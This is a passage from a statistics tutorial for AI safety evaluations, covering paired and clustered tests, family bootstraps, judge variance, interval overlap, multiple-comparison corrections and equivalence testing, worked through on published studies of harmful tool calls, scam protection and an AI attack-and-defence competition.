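It is also a mistake to add a second stage that redraws ten responses within each chosen scenario, even though this would copy both levels of the data. The observed scenario rates already include the chance variation from having only ten responses each, so redrawing the responses counts that variation nearly twice. In the invented experiment, the standard error would be 3.11 points, about 10% too large.

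### McNemar's test

When each scenario has one response per condition, the standard paired test is the one that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose an experimenter keeps only the first response to each scenario and finds this:

| | Harmful with warning | Harmless with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful at baseline | 11 scenarios | 19 scenarios |
| Harmless at baseline | 7 scenarios | 63 scenarios |

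The rates are again 30% and 18%. The 74 scenarios with the same label in both conditions don't help to decide which condition is worse. If the warning had no effect, each of the other 26 would be equally likely to change in either direction. With b scenarios harmful only at baseline and c harmful only with the warning, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 12 / √26 = 2.35,

with a p-value of 0.019. The exact version asks how often 26 fair coin tosses would split 19 to 7 or more unevenly, and gives 0.029. It is safer when b + c is small. Ignoring the pairing would give a z of 2.01.

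McNemar's test doesn't give an effect size, so a report also needs the difference, (b − c)/n, which is 12 points here. The standard error of the difference is √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n, or 5.0 points. The test doesn't apply to the full data set, because matching baseline and warning responses in order would create 1,000 pairs in clusters of ten, and pairs in the same cluster aren't independent.

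### Families of related scenarios

Scenarios can themselves come in groups. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shifting a model's activations changes how often it proposes harmful tool calls (instructions to outside software). Each condition had 800 responses, from 40 scenarios in five languages with four sampling seeds each. Many scenarios were variations of one another, so the 40 formed only 19 families.

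Bonás and colleagues resampled whole families 10,000 times, keeping all the translations, seeds and conditions of a family together. Their published counts make it possible to compute the naive intervals as well:

| Model and direction of the shift | Change in harmful calls | Naive 95% interval | Family bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, fewer | −6.0 points | −9.7 to −2.3 | −10.8 to −1.0 |
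| Llama-3.1-8B, fewer | −26.5 points | −31.4 to −22.0 | −31.6 to −20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, more | +19.7 points | 14.8 to 24.0 | 7.5 to 34.5 |

The family interval is about 1.2 times as wide as the naive one for Llama's decrease and 2.9 times as wide for its increase, although both effects come from the same 40 scenarios. A paired analysis largely cancels differences between families in how often the model misbehaves, so the interval becomes wide when the intervention's effect differs between families. For the increase, the effect must have differed a great deal. The z for the increase falls from 8.2 with the naive interval to about 2.9 with the family interval.

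Family intervals can also be narrower than naive ones. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models protect users from housing scams, using 300 conversations in 20 families. Each family had three legitimate conversations and three for each of four types of scam. The study also resampled whole families. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 24.2% of the 240 scams, with an interval from 13.3 to 37.1%, more than twice as wide as the naive one. GPT-4.1-mini intervened in 50.0%, with an interval from 44.6 to 55.4%, about 15% narrower than the naive one. This is probably because GPT-4.1-mini's decisions depended mainly on the type of scam. Every family had the same mix of types, so the families' rates were more alike than they would be if the cases were independent.

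Qwen2.5-7B never intervened in 240 cases, so its bootstrap interval was 0 to 0%. Resampling families doesn't fix this, because every resample still contains only zeros. Wilson's upper limit is 1.6% if all 240 cases are treated as independent, and 16% if each of the 20 families is counted as a single case. The 1.6% limit is too low if cases in the same family tend to have similar outcomes, while the 16% limit is very cautious.

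The right unit to resample is the largest one that a repeat of the experiment would draw afresh. If new scenarios would come in new families, that unit is the family. If a repeat would always use the same five languages, language is part of the design and not a cluster. When a condition involves training, each training run is a cluster too. A good fit to the design-effect formula doesn't show that a grouping is the right one to resample, because the formula fits any grouping that explains variance, whether or not a repeat would change the groups. Qiu demonstrates this with the maths test MATH-500, which has no known sources. Grouping its problems by subject and difficulty gave a ρ of 0.40, and the formula predicted the extra variation fairly well. But when Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every draw, the naive intervals contained the true score 99% of the time.

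Resampling groups is unreliable when there are few of them. For 19 families of equal size, the percentile bootstrap interval is about 9% narrower than a t-interval computed from the family averages, so the PRISM intervals are probably slightly too narrow. Qiu found that on GSM-Symbolic, 95% intervals from a template bootstrap contained the true accuracy 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 82% with four repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one, because every resample then contains the same repository.

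Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier models' results on the same test, and multiplying the naive standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). This correction restored coverage to 93–98%, even with a single repository. It worked less well for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell as low as 76%. Jailbreak researchers who report whether any of several attempts broke a model's rules use the same kind of statistic, so the correction may not work for them.

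### More scenarios or more responses

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. For a paired difference between two conditions with k scenarios and m responses each, this becomes

Var(difference) = ( V_scenario + V_response / m ) / k.

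V_scenario is the variance of the true effect across scenarios. V_response is the variance of single responses around their scenario's true rate, summed over the two conditions. In the invented experiment, V_response is 0.179, estimated from the ten responses per scenario. The 100 observed differences have a variance of 0.0805. Subtracting the responses' contribution, 0.179/10, leaves a V_scenario of 0.063.

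These two numbers predict the precision of any other design. With 1,000 responses per condition, the standard error would be:

| Scenarios | Responses to each | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.55 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.22 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.84 points |
| 20 | 50 | 5.75 points |

If responses were the only cost, one response to each of 1,000 scenarios would be best. But someone has to write and check each scenario. The most precise design for a given budget uses

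m = √( (V_response / V_scenario) × (cost of a scenario / cost of one response in each condition) ).

If a scenario costs $10 and a pair of responses costs 10 cents, this gives about 17 responses per scenario. If another model writes the scenarios for 10 cents each, the number drops to about two.

Miller's sample-size formula uses the same components. For 80% power to detect a difference δ, written as a fraction, the experiment needs

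k = 7.85 × ( V_scenario + V_response / m ) / δ².

With ten responses per scenario, detecting a 12-point fall requires 44 scenarios, or 440 responses per condition. Cohen's formula, which assumes that responses are independent, gave 196 responses per condition. With one response per scenario, pairing reduces the requirement to 132.

Repeated sampling helps more when prediction noise is larger than data noise. After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that this is usually the case in paired comparisons, because similar models tend to find the same questions hard. Pairing and averaging therefore work best together. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to about 8 points, and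 using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the paired z rose from 1.7 with one attempt per task to 3.5 after Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive training checkpoints of each model.

Having the model always choose its most probable token also removes response noise, but Miller advises against it. If each answer is a single word and the scenarios' true rates of harmful answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the variance between scenarios is 1/12. Always choosing the most probable token makes each scenario's answer either always harmful or always harmless, which triples the variance to 1/4. This turns response noise, which more responses per scenario could reduce, into scenario noise, which only more scenarios can reduce. When a single token decides the label, it is better to use the model's probability for that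 token as the score.

### When to pay for more judges

A judge that labels every response puts the whole experiment into one cluster. If it is too strict, more scenarios and more responses will not average the strictness away. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put this into a formula. With n scenarios, m responses each and K judges drawn from a panel of K_tot, the variance of a model's average score is

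σ²_scenario/n + σ²_response/(nm) + σ²_residual/(nmK) + (σ²_judge/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1).

The number of scenarios appears in every term except the last. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and then judge one another's answers. With one response per question and one judge, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance. For GPT-5.2, the judge term was 0.339 and the scenario term was 0.008.

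Rotating the judges cancels out their average leanings without any extra judging. CyclicJudge does this by giving each response to the next judge in turn. With five judgements per question, rotation cut the variance not due to the choice of questions by 27 to 40% compared with picking a judge at random each time. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials with a single judge and in 20% with rotation. However, the panel's average is only a reference point, and rotation can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

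Messing found that naive standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, which corresponds to a design effect of between 4.5 and 11. For AILuminate, where the judges mattered most, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats of every combination would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. In Chatbot Arena, people vote between two models' answers. With 2,000 matches from its data, naive 95% intervals from one judge and one wording covered the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches, because the intervals were wide enough to include the judge's error.

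Kaplan gives the opposite advice, that adding questions increases precision more than using a better judge. This is largely because that study used the same judge to compare two versions of a model, and the judge's strictness cancels out if it is equal for both. Equal strictness is usually a reasonable starting assumption when comparing one model before and after a change.

The estimated difference between two conditions can depend heavily on the judge when the conditions are different models. In the MT-Bench data, Qwen 2.5 7B as judge rated its own answers 0.11 points above GPT-5.2's on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.2 rated Qwen's answers 2.58 points below its own. The estimate can also depend on the judge when both conditions use the same model. Bonás and colleagues had three judges label the harmful tool calls of Llama-3.1-70B, and the estimated reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending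 on the judge. The family bootstrap interval, which used one judge's labels, ran from 23 to 47 points, so changing the judge could move the estimate outside it.

A small pilot can show whether to spend money on more judges or more scenarios. Two or three judges label the same responses from both conditions, and the experimenter computes the difference between conditions separately for each judge. If the differences agree, one judge is enough and the money should go to scenarios. If they don't, more judges are worth paying for, and each scenario's responses from both conditions should go to the same judge so that the pairing still cancels that judge's bias.

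### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Resampling one kind of unit becomes awkward when the data have scenarios within families, several languages and several judges. A hierarchical model describes all of these levels at once. For the invented experiment, a simple version gives scenario s these log odds of a harmful response:

baseline: a + u_s

warning: a + b + u_s + v_s

Here a is the typical log odds at baseline and b is the typical effect of the warning. The term u_s represents how tempting the scenario is, and v_s is the difference between the warning's effect in that scenario and its typical effect. The model assumes that the u and v terms come from normal distributions centred on zero, and it estimates the spread of each from the data. Families and judges have their own terms. A Bayesian analysis adds a prior for a, b and each spread, and reports a probability distribution for the effect.

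The main benefit is partial pooling, which pulls each scenario's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the scenario has little data. With an average rate of 30% and ρ = 0.5, a simple model of this type estimates a rate of 65% for a scenario whose only response was harmful, and 94% for one with ten harmful responses out of ten. Treating each scenario separately would give 100% for both.

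Luettgau and colleagues (2025) developed this approach at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Zhu and colleagues cite that work for its use of partial pooling when data are scarce. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of Google's AI tutor, used Bayesian hierarchical regressions because the same people rated each system several times, and treating their ratings as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

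These models need more assumptions than a bootstrap. With only two or three families, the data provide little information about how much families vary, so the width of the interval depends largely on the prior. This dependence is an advantage if the prior comes from earlier results, as in Qiu's remedy, but a weakness if the prior is a software default. The coefficient b is a change in log odds for a typical scenario, so to get a difference in percentage points, the analyst has to predict each scenario's rate with and without the warning and average the differences.

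*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the software package evalstats, acknowledges that Bayesian methods are better founded in small studies and that their probability statements mean what people mistakenly take confidence intervals to mean. The package still uses conventional intervals, with a Bayesian version left for future work. Conventional intervals are a sensible choice for two conditions and 100 unrelated scenarios, because a paired bootstrap gives much the same answer as a Bayesian model with fewer assumptions. A hierarchical model is worth the effort when there are several kinds of grouping, very unequal numbers of responses, or few responses per scenario.

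### When the benchmark is the whole population

Resampling scenarios, individually or in groups, treats them as a sample from a larger population, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Some researchers object that a benchmark is a fixed list of items that nobody drew at random, that every model is tested on the same items, and that the score measures performance on that list alone.

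If only the listed scenarios matter, V_scenario drops out of the formula and only the responses vary. The standard error in the invented experiment becomes √(0.179/1,000) = 1.34 points, and the interval runs from 9.4 to 14.6 points. The naive interval is too wide for a fixed list because it counts differences between scenarios as chance variation. It is still too narrow if the list is a sample, because it treats each response as if it had its own scenario. To bootstrap with a fixed list, the analyst keeps all 100 scenarios and redraws the responses within each one.

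The fixed view is sometimes right. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are public and a set of important unsolved problems. The fixed view also suits a company that has promised to keep a model below a limit on a named test. A fixed list can also be larger than the sample. If the 100 scenarios were a random draw from a fixed collection of 400, V_scenario would be multiplied by 1 − 100/400, and the standard error would be 2.55 points. Qiu found that leaving out such corrections made predictions of the extra variation wrong by 13 to 35%.

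Most safety claims, such as a developer's claim that a warning reduces harmful behaviour, are about future conversations as well as the scenarios on the list. Treating the scenarios as fixed gives no interval for those conversations. It also makes trivial changes look important. Suppose a reworded prompt has no effect on average across all possible scenarios, but its effect varies between scenarios as much as the warning's does. On any particular list of 100 scenarios, the true difference would typically be about 2.5 points in one direction or the other. With enough responses, the experimenter would find that difference significant every time, but a second list of 100 could easily show a difference in the opposite direction.

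Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, shows how much can depend on the choice of what to resample. Its published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in its ranking. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and for the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

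The scenarios are not a random sample. People wrote or collected them, often choosing ones that had worked against earlier models. The paired standard error of 2.84 points therefore estimates how much the result would vary with other scenarios from the same kind of source, not how much it would differ in real use.

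## What overlapping and non-overlapping intervals show

Many papers plot each condition's rate with its own 95% interval, and readers compare conditions by checking whether the intervals overlap. If each interval is valid, the difference is significant when the intervals don't overlap, but it can still be significant when they do. Many researchers read overlap as meaning that the difference isn't significant.

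Two 95% intervals are separate when the gap between the estimates exceeds the two inner arms added together, where an arm is the distance from an estimate to one end of its interval:

|p₁ − p₂| > 1.96 (SE₁ + SE₂).

A test at the 5% level asks for less. For independent conditions it requires

|p₁ − p₂| > 1.96 √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

When two conditions are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). This is always smaller than SE₁ + SE₂, just as the longest side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. In a paired comparison, the standard error of the difference also depends on the correlation r between the conditions. It is largest when r is −1, where it equals SE₁ + SE₂. Intervals that don't overlap therefore imply a significant difference whatever the correlation, provided that both standard errors are right.

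When the two standard errors are equal, two 95% intervals that just touch have centres 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is 1.41 times that of either estimate, so z is 2.77 and the p-value is 0.0056. A reader who accepts a difference only when the intervals don't overlap is in effect testing at the 0.6% level instead of the 5% level.

Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the overlap method with the standard test for large samples. The overlap method gives fewer false alarms but misses more real differences. They advise against using it for formal testing unless the analyst knows its faults and lacks the information for a proper test. An experiment with an 80% chance of a significant result on the standard test has only a 51% chance of producing separate intervals, and it would need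 about two-thirds more responses to raise that to 80%.

*On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means* (Ryan and Leadbetter, 2002) shows that two groups can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. In a survey of Texas schoolchildren about bicycle helmets, 67.2% of those in grades 4 to 6 agreed that students must wear helmets, against 41.9% in grades 7 and 8. The intervals overlapped by 0.3 percentage points, but the difference was significant (z = 2.58, p = 0.0099). Ryan and Leadbetter also calculated that, with rates of 65% and 40%, the intervals overlap despite a significant difference for any group size from 30 to 57.

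The disagreement shrinks when one estimate is much more precise than the other. Maghsoodloo and Huang (2010), in *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals*, derive the exact error rate for any ratio of standard errors, along with the confidence level at which touching intervals would match a 5% test:

| Larger standard error divided by smaller | p-value when 95% intervals just touch | Level that would match a 5% test |
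|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 83.4% |
| 2 | 0.009 | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.021 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 92.7% |

When one of the two numbers is a fixed limit with no sampling error, checking whether the other number's 95% interval includes that limit is the same as testing for a difference at the 5% level.

### Estimating a p-value from a figure

A reader who has only a figure can estimate a p-value from it with the rules in *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008). The rules use the overlap between the two intervals, measured as a share of the average length of the two overlapping arms.

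| Position of the two 95% intervals | Cumming's rule | Exact p-value with equal standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of one whole arm | about 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Overlap of half an arm | about 0.05 | 0.038 |
| Just touching | about 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Gap of half an arm | about 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The rules are slightly conservative, so they tolerate some difference in size and spread between samples. Cumming recommends them for means when each sample has at least ten observations and neither arm is more than twice as long as the other. He then tested many pairs of rates, with sample sizes from 2 to 100,000. When the longer arm was at most twice the length of the shorter, an overlap of half an arm nearly always gave a p-value between 0.025 and 0.05, even for very small samples and rates near 0 or 100%.

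Non-overlapping intervals reliably indicate a significant difference only if the interval method has accurate coverage. For example, when one set of 100 responses contains no harmful responses and another contains five, the percentile bootstrap intervals do not overlap, even though the difference is not significant by Fisher's exact test. The Wilson intervals for the same data do overlap.

Some figures show bars of one standard error instead of a 95% interval. For independent conditions, the rule for reading these bars is nearly the opposite. If two of them overlap, the difference is never significant at the 5% level, because even bars that just touch give a z of at most 1.41 and a p-value of at least 0.16. A significant difference needs a gap of about one standard error between the bars. The two kinds of bar look identical, so a reader can tell which rule applies only from the caption.

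Experienced researchers misjudge what overlapping intervals show. Cumming reports that Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 articles in health journals that treated the point where two 95% intervals just touch as the boundary of significance. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) describes a study in which 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine adjusted a figure until two means looked just significantly different. Many confused confidence intervals with standard error bars, and many did not see that it matters whether the means come from separate groups or from the same one. Cumming's rules don't apply to the same group measured twice, because neither interval contains information about the correlation between the two measurements.

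### Intervals drawn for comparison

An author can draw intervals for which the familiar rule is correct, so that two intervals overlap exactly when the difference is not significant at the 5% level. If the conditions are independent and have equal standard errors, bars extending 1.39 standard errors on each side touch when the p-value is 0.05. Each bar is an 83.4% confidence interval for its own condition.

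Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, derived this level and checked the algebra by simulating 10,000 pairs of samples from a normal distribution. Simulations alone, in an earlier paper by Payton, had given a level of about 85%. In those earlier simulations, 95% intervals for two samples from the same population did not overlap in only 0.39% of pairs with five observations per sample and 0.55% with 50. Payton and colleagues recommend the method for quantities that have no standard test, such as the dose of a pathogen that kills half the insects.

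In *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, Corotto argues that comparative intervals should be used much more widely, because so many readers judge significance by overlap anyway and figures should make that judgement correct. Some published figures already do. For example, *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, which reports a dice experiment, shows intervals adjusted so that bars that don't overlap mean a p-value of 5% or less.

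Cumming objects that readers will take almost any error bar for a 95% interval, whatever the caption says, and will then think the estimates are more precise than they are. A figure can reduce this risk by marking each bar with an inner tick for comparisons and an outer tick for the 95% interval.

Comparative intervals suit independent conditions of similar precision, but most safety experiments use the same scenarios in every condition, so the results aren't independent. In the invented experiment, the bars would have to shrink to 0.89 clustered standard errors on each side to match the paired test, which makes them 63% intervals. With a third condition, each pair might need a different confidence level. It is simpler to plot the difference between the conditions with its own 95% interval and a line at zero.

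### An attack-and-defence competition

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, asked whether AI agents are better at attacking computers or defending them. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for security exercises. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into their opponent's. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4. An attack succeeded if it gained initial access to the opponent's machine, and a defence succeeded if it repaired at least one vulnerability.

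| Role | Successes | Rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 13 of 46 | 28.3% | 17.3 to 42.5% |
| Defence | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | 40.2 to 67.8% |

The intervals overlap by 2.3 points, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0193, and Cohen's h is −0.537. The overlap is 16% of an arm (the distance from an estimate to one end of its interval), so Cumming's rule correctly puts the p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. Balassone and colleagues relied on the test here, not the overlap.

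The paper is less careful when it tightens the definition of a successful defence. The success rate fell to 23.9% when the defender also had to keep the machine's services running throughout, and to 15.2% when the opponent also had to fail to get in. The paper says the intervals for these rates "now overlap" with the interval for attack and treats this as an early sign that the advantage has gone, but the interval for the looser definition overlapped with it too. The formal tests, with p-values of 0.81 and 0.21, are better evidence that the data no longer show a difference. The paper calls the first effect (h = 0.10) small and the second (h = 0.32) medium, although both are below Cohen's values for those labels.

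Fisher's test treats the 92 results as independent, but Balassone and colleagues knew they were paired. They defend the test as conservative, arguing that a paired analysis could only strengthen a significant result. That is true only if results within pairs are positively correlated. If the correlation is negative, ignoring the pairing makes the p-value too small. A negative correlation is quite possible here, since a defender who repairs the machine quickly makes it harder to attack.

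The paper's full list of matches shows that eight teams succeeded in both roles, five only in attack, 17 only in defence and 16 in neither. Success in the two roles has a slight positive correlation of 0.09, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.017, a little lower than Fisher's. Pairing each attack with the opponent's defence of the attacked machine happens to give the same four counts. If no team had succeeded in both roles, the same totals of 13 successful attacks and 25 successful defences would have given a McNemar p-value of 0.07.

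The two teams in a match also faced the same machine, and their results are similar. Using one difference between the teams for each of the 23 matches raises the p-value to 0.03. The published list shows four machines in two matches each, and defence did better than attack on all four. Treating the matches on each machine as a cluster gives a p-value of about 0.07. Defenders may still have an advantage on this measure, but the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.0193 suggests, and the claim that pairing could only strengthen it is wrong.

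### Separate intervals that use the wrong unit

Non-overlapping intervals guarantee a significant difference only if SE₁ and SE₂ are right. In the invented experiment, the naive intervals, which ignore clustering, are 6.8 points apart (27.2 to 32.8% and 15.6 to 20.4%). The clustered intervals, 23.3 to 36.7% and 12.4 to 23.6%, overlap by 0.3 points.

With clustered standard errors of 3.40 and 2.85 points, the two intervals overlap slightly, because the rates differ by 12 points and would need to differ by more than 12.25 for the intervals to separate. An unpaired test needs a difference of only 8.7 points, and the paired test needs 5.6. The paired interval for the difference, 6.4 to 17.6 points, is well above zero, so anyone who applied the overlap rule to the clustered intervals would wrongly dismiss the difference. The naive intervals led to the right conclusion, but only because they ignore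 clustering and are therefore too narrow.

The naive intervals could easily have suggested a difference between prompts where none existed. Suppose two prompts have exactly the same effect, and an experimenter tests each on its own 100 scenarios, with ten responses per scenario and the same intraclass correlation of 0.5. The naive 95% intervals would be separate in about 24% of such experiments, compared with 0.6% if the responses were independent. Testing both prompts on the same scenarios helps, because the shared difficulty of the scenarios cancels out, but the intervals would still be separate in about 7% of experiments if the prompts' effects varied between scenarios as much as the warning's did.

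The reliability of a gap between two intervals therefore depends on the unit used to compute them. Collecting more responses per scenario makes the problem worse, because naive intervals, which treat every response as independent, keep narrowing while the real uncertainty hardly changes. If a paper reports non-overlapping intervals but not the number of scenarios, a reader can't tell whether the gap is meaningful.

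Overlapping intervals don't by themselves show that two models perform equally well. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and software on Terminal-Bench, the intervals widened and overlapped for all 16 pairs of neighbouring models. But the models attempted the same 89 tasks, so a paired comparison could still find a difference within some of those pairs.

### Three or more conditions

A set of k conditions has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which gives 3 for three conditions, 15 for six and 45 for ten. If every condition had the same true rate and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among m tests at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95ᵐ, or 54% for 15 tests. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate.

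Pairwise tests aren't independent, because many of them share a condition. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering 400 questions. The six uncorrected pairwise tests gave at least one false alarm in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions, which is less than the 26% expected from independent tests but almost four times the intended 5%.

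The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 15 tests each need a p-value below 0.05/15 = 0.0033. It cut the false alarms in the simulation to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
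3. Stop at the first p-value that fails. It and all the larger ones are not significant.

Mandujano Reyes applied both to six open models of about 7 billion parameters, using 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 to 29.1% for Mistral-7B-v0.1. Five of the 15 paired tests had p-values below 0.05:

| Pair | Difference | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant after correction |
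|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1 and Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 points | below 0.001 | 0.0033 | yes |
| Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 and Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 points | 0.001 | 0.0036 | yes |
| Mistral-v0.1 and Yi-6B | 3.8 points | 0.003 | 0.0038 | yes |
| Mistral-v0.1 and Qwen1.5 | 3.7 points | 0.009 | 0.0042 | no |
| Yi-6B-Chat and Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 points | 0.010 | not needed | no |

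A chart of the six models with separate 95% intervals would have hidden most of these differences, because the published standard errors give non-overlapping intervals for only one of the 15 pairs, the best and worst models. Unpaired tests also found five nominally significant differences, but pairing still mattered because only the largest would have remained significant after the correction without it.

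The third pair is close to the threshold. When Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model with random effects for subjects and questions, the pair's p-value rose to 0.0034, above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033. The paper presents this as a sign that such a ranking can be fragile. Under Holm's method, though, the limit for the third p-value is 0.0038, so the same three pairs are significant in both analyses.

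Mandujano Reyes recommends first using a repeated-measures analysis of variance to test whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if they do. For the six models, this test gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 when it ignored which answers belonged to the same question. The test is a useful summary, but it isn't necessary before a Bonferroni or Holm correction, because each controls the family-wise error rate without a preliminary test.

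Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. An experiment with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 45% at Bonferroni's threshold for 15 tests. When the tests look for new harms after an update, missing a harm may be worse than raising a false alarm that someone can check with more data. Cumming cites the statistician Dave Saville, who defended uncorrected tests provided that researchers treat their findings as possible effects to investigate, not as established results. That policy is reasonable for screening but poor for a published claim that one model is safer than another, particularly if researchers chose the pair because its gap was the largest. For figures with many comparisons, Cumming suggests an informal standard of p below 0.01, which roughly means looking for intervals that do not overlap.

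An experimenter can avoid much of the cost by planning fewer comparisons. Suppose an experiment has a baseline and five warnings. If the question is whether each warning beats the baseline, there are five tests instead of 15, and Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01. If the question is whether warnings work in general, one planned contrast answers it:

contrast = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)/5 − p_baseline.

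A contrast is a weighted sum of rates whose weights add to zero. When the conditions share scenarios, the analyst computes the contrast for each scenario, averages the results, and finds the standard error as for an ordinary paired difference. The experimenter has to choose the contrast before seeing the results, because otherwise the test needs correcting for every contrast that could have been chosen. This precaution matters less for strong effects. In the invented experiment, the warning's effect has a paired z of 4.23 and a p-value of about 0.00002, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 tests.

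### A significant result beside a non-significant one

Papers often test an intervention on two models, find a significant effect on only one, and conclude that the intervention works on that model but not on the other. Supporting that conclusion requires testing the difference between the two effects.

Suppose the warning lowers harmful responses by 12 points in one model and by 5 points in a second, which the experimenter tests on a different set of 100 scenarios. If each effect has a standard error of 2.84 points, z is 4.23 for the first effect, which is significant, and 1.76 for the second, which is not. The effects differ by 7 points with a standard error of √(2.84² + 2.84²) = 4.02, so z for the difference is 1.74 and the p-value is 0.08. The data are not strong evidence that the warning works better on the first model, let alone that it fails on the second.

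In the MMLU-Pro results, Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 scored significantly higher than Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 after the correction, but Yi-6B-Chat did not. Yet v0.2 and Yi-6B-Chat differed by only 0.7 points, with a p-value of 0.60. Sorting the models by whether they significantly beat v0.1 would therefore put two nearly identical scores in different groups.

A statistically significant estimate can be less precise than a non-significant one. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists the belief that significant estimates are necessarily more precise among common errors about intervals, alongside the overlap rule. An interval of 1 to 25 points excludes zero and one of −1 to 3 points includes it, but the second gives a far more precise estimate of its effect.

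### How to show that a difference is negligible

Overlapping intervals, like a non-significant p-value, are weak evidence that a change to a model has not made it more harmful. Fitzgerald (2024) explains in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* that equivalence tests can provide significant evidence that an effect is practically zero.

The analyst first sets an equivalence margin Δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The analyst then usually runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against the hypothesis that the true difference is −Δ or lower and the other against the hypothesis that it is Δ or higher. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The level is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

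For safety, usually only an increase in harm matters, so one of the two tests is enough. Suppose a developer retrains a model to write better code, accepts a rise in the harmful rate of up to 3 points, and tests both versions on 100 shared scenarios. The rate rises by 1 point with a standard error of 2.84. The upper limit is 1 + 1.645 × 2.84 = 5.7 points, so the experiment hasn't ruled out an unacceptable rise, even though the change is far from significant. If retraining truly had no effect on the average rate, the experiment would need about 550 scenarios to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 3 points or more.

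A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can make almost any estimate count as negligible. Fitzgerald therefore recommends asking independent experts or stakeholders for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. A margin of 3 points may be tolerable for rude replies but would be far too wide for help with weapons.

Fitzgerald also proposes a three-sided test for whether an effect is meaningfully negative, practically zero or meaningfully positive. An imprecise estimate may support none of the three, in which case the result should be reported as inconclusive. An effect can also be both statistically significant and practically equivalent to zero. For example, a rise of 1 point with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.6 is significantly different from zero but negligible if the margin is 3 points.

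The stricter comparisons in the attack-and-defence study are inconclusive. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the two roles were near parity once defenders had to keep services running. Attackers' success rate was 4.3 percentage points higher than that of these defenders, with a 90% interval from −10.7 to 19.4 points, so the data are compatible with a clear advantage for either side. If the roles were truly equal, a study would need about 330 independent results per role, instead of 46, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were within 10 points of each other.

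## Training seeds, sampling seeds and how many runs to make

The warning in the invented experiment was text in a prompt, so one finished model was enough to test it. If a developer instead trained the model to heed such warnings, the 12-point difference would come from a single training run, and another run might give 8 points or 15. Repeating the experiment with new training seeds would measure this variation, but only for the random choices that those seeds control.

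### What a seed fixes

| What the seed controls | What a new seed changes | What repeated runs can show |
|---|---|---|
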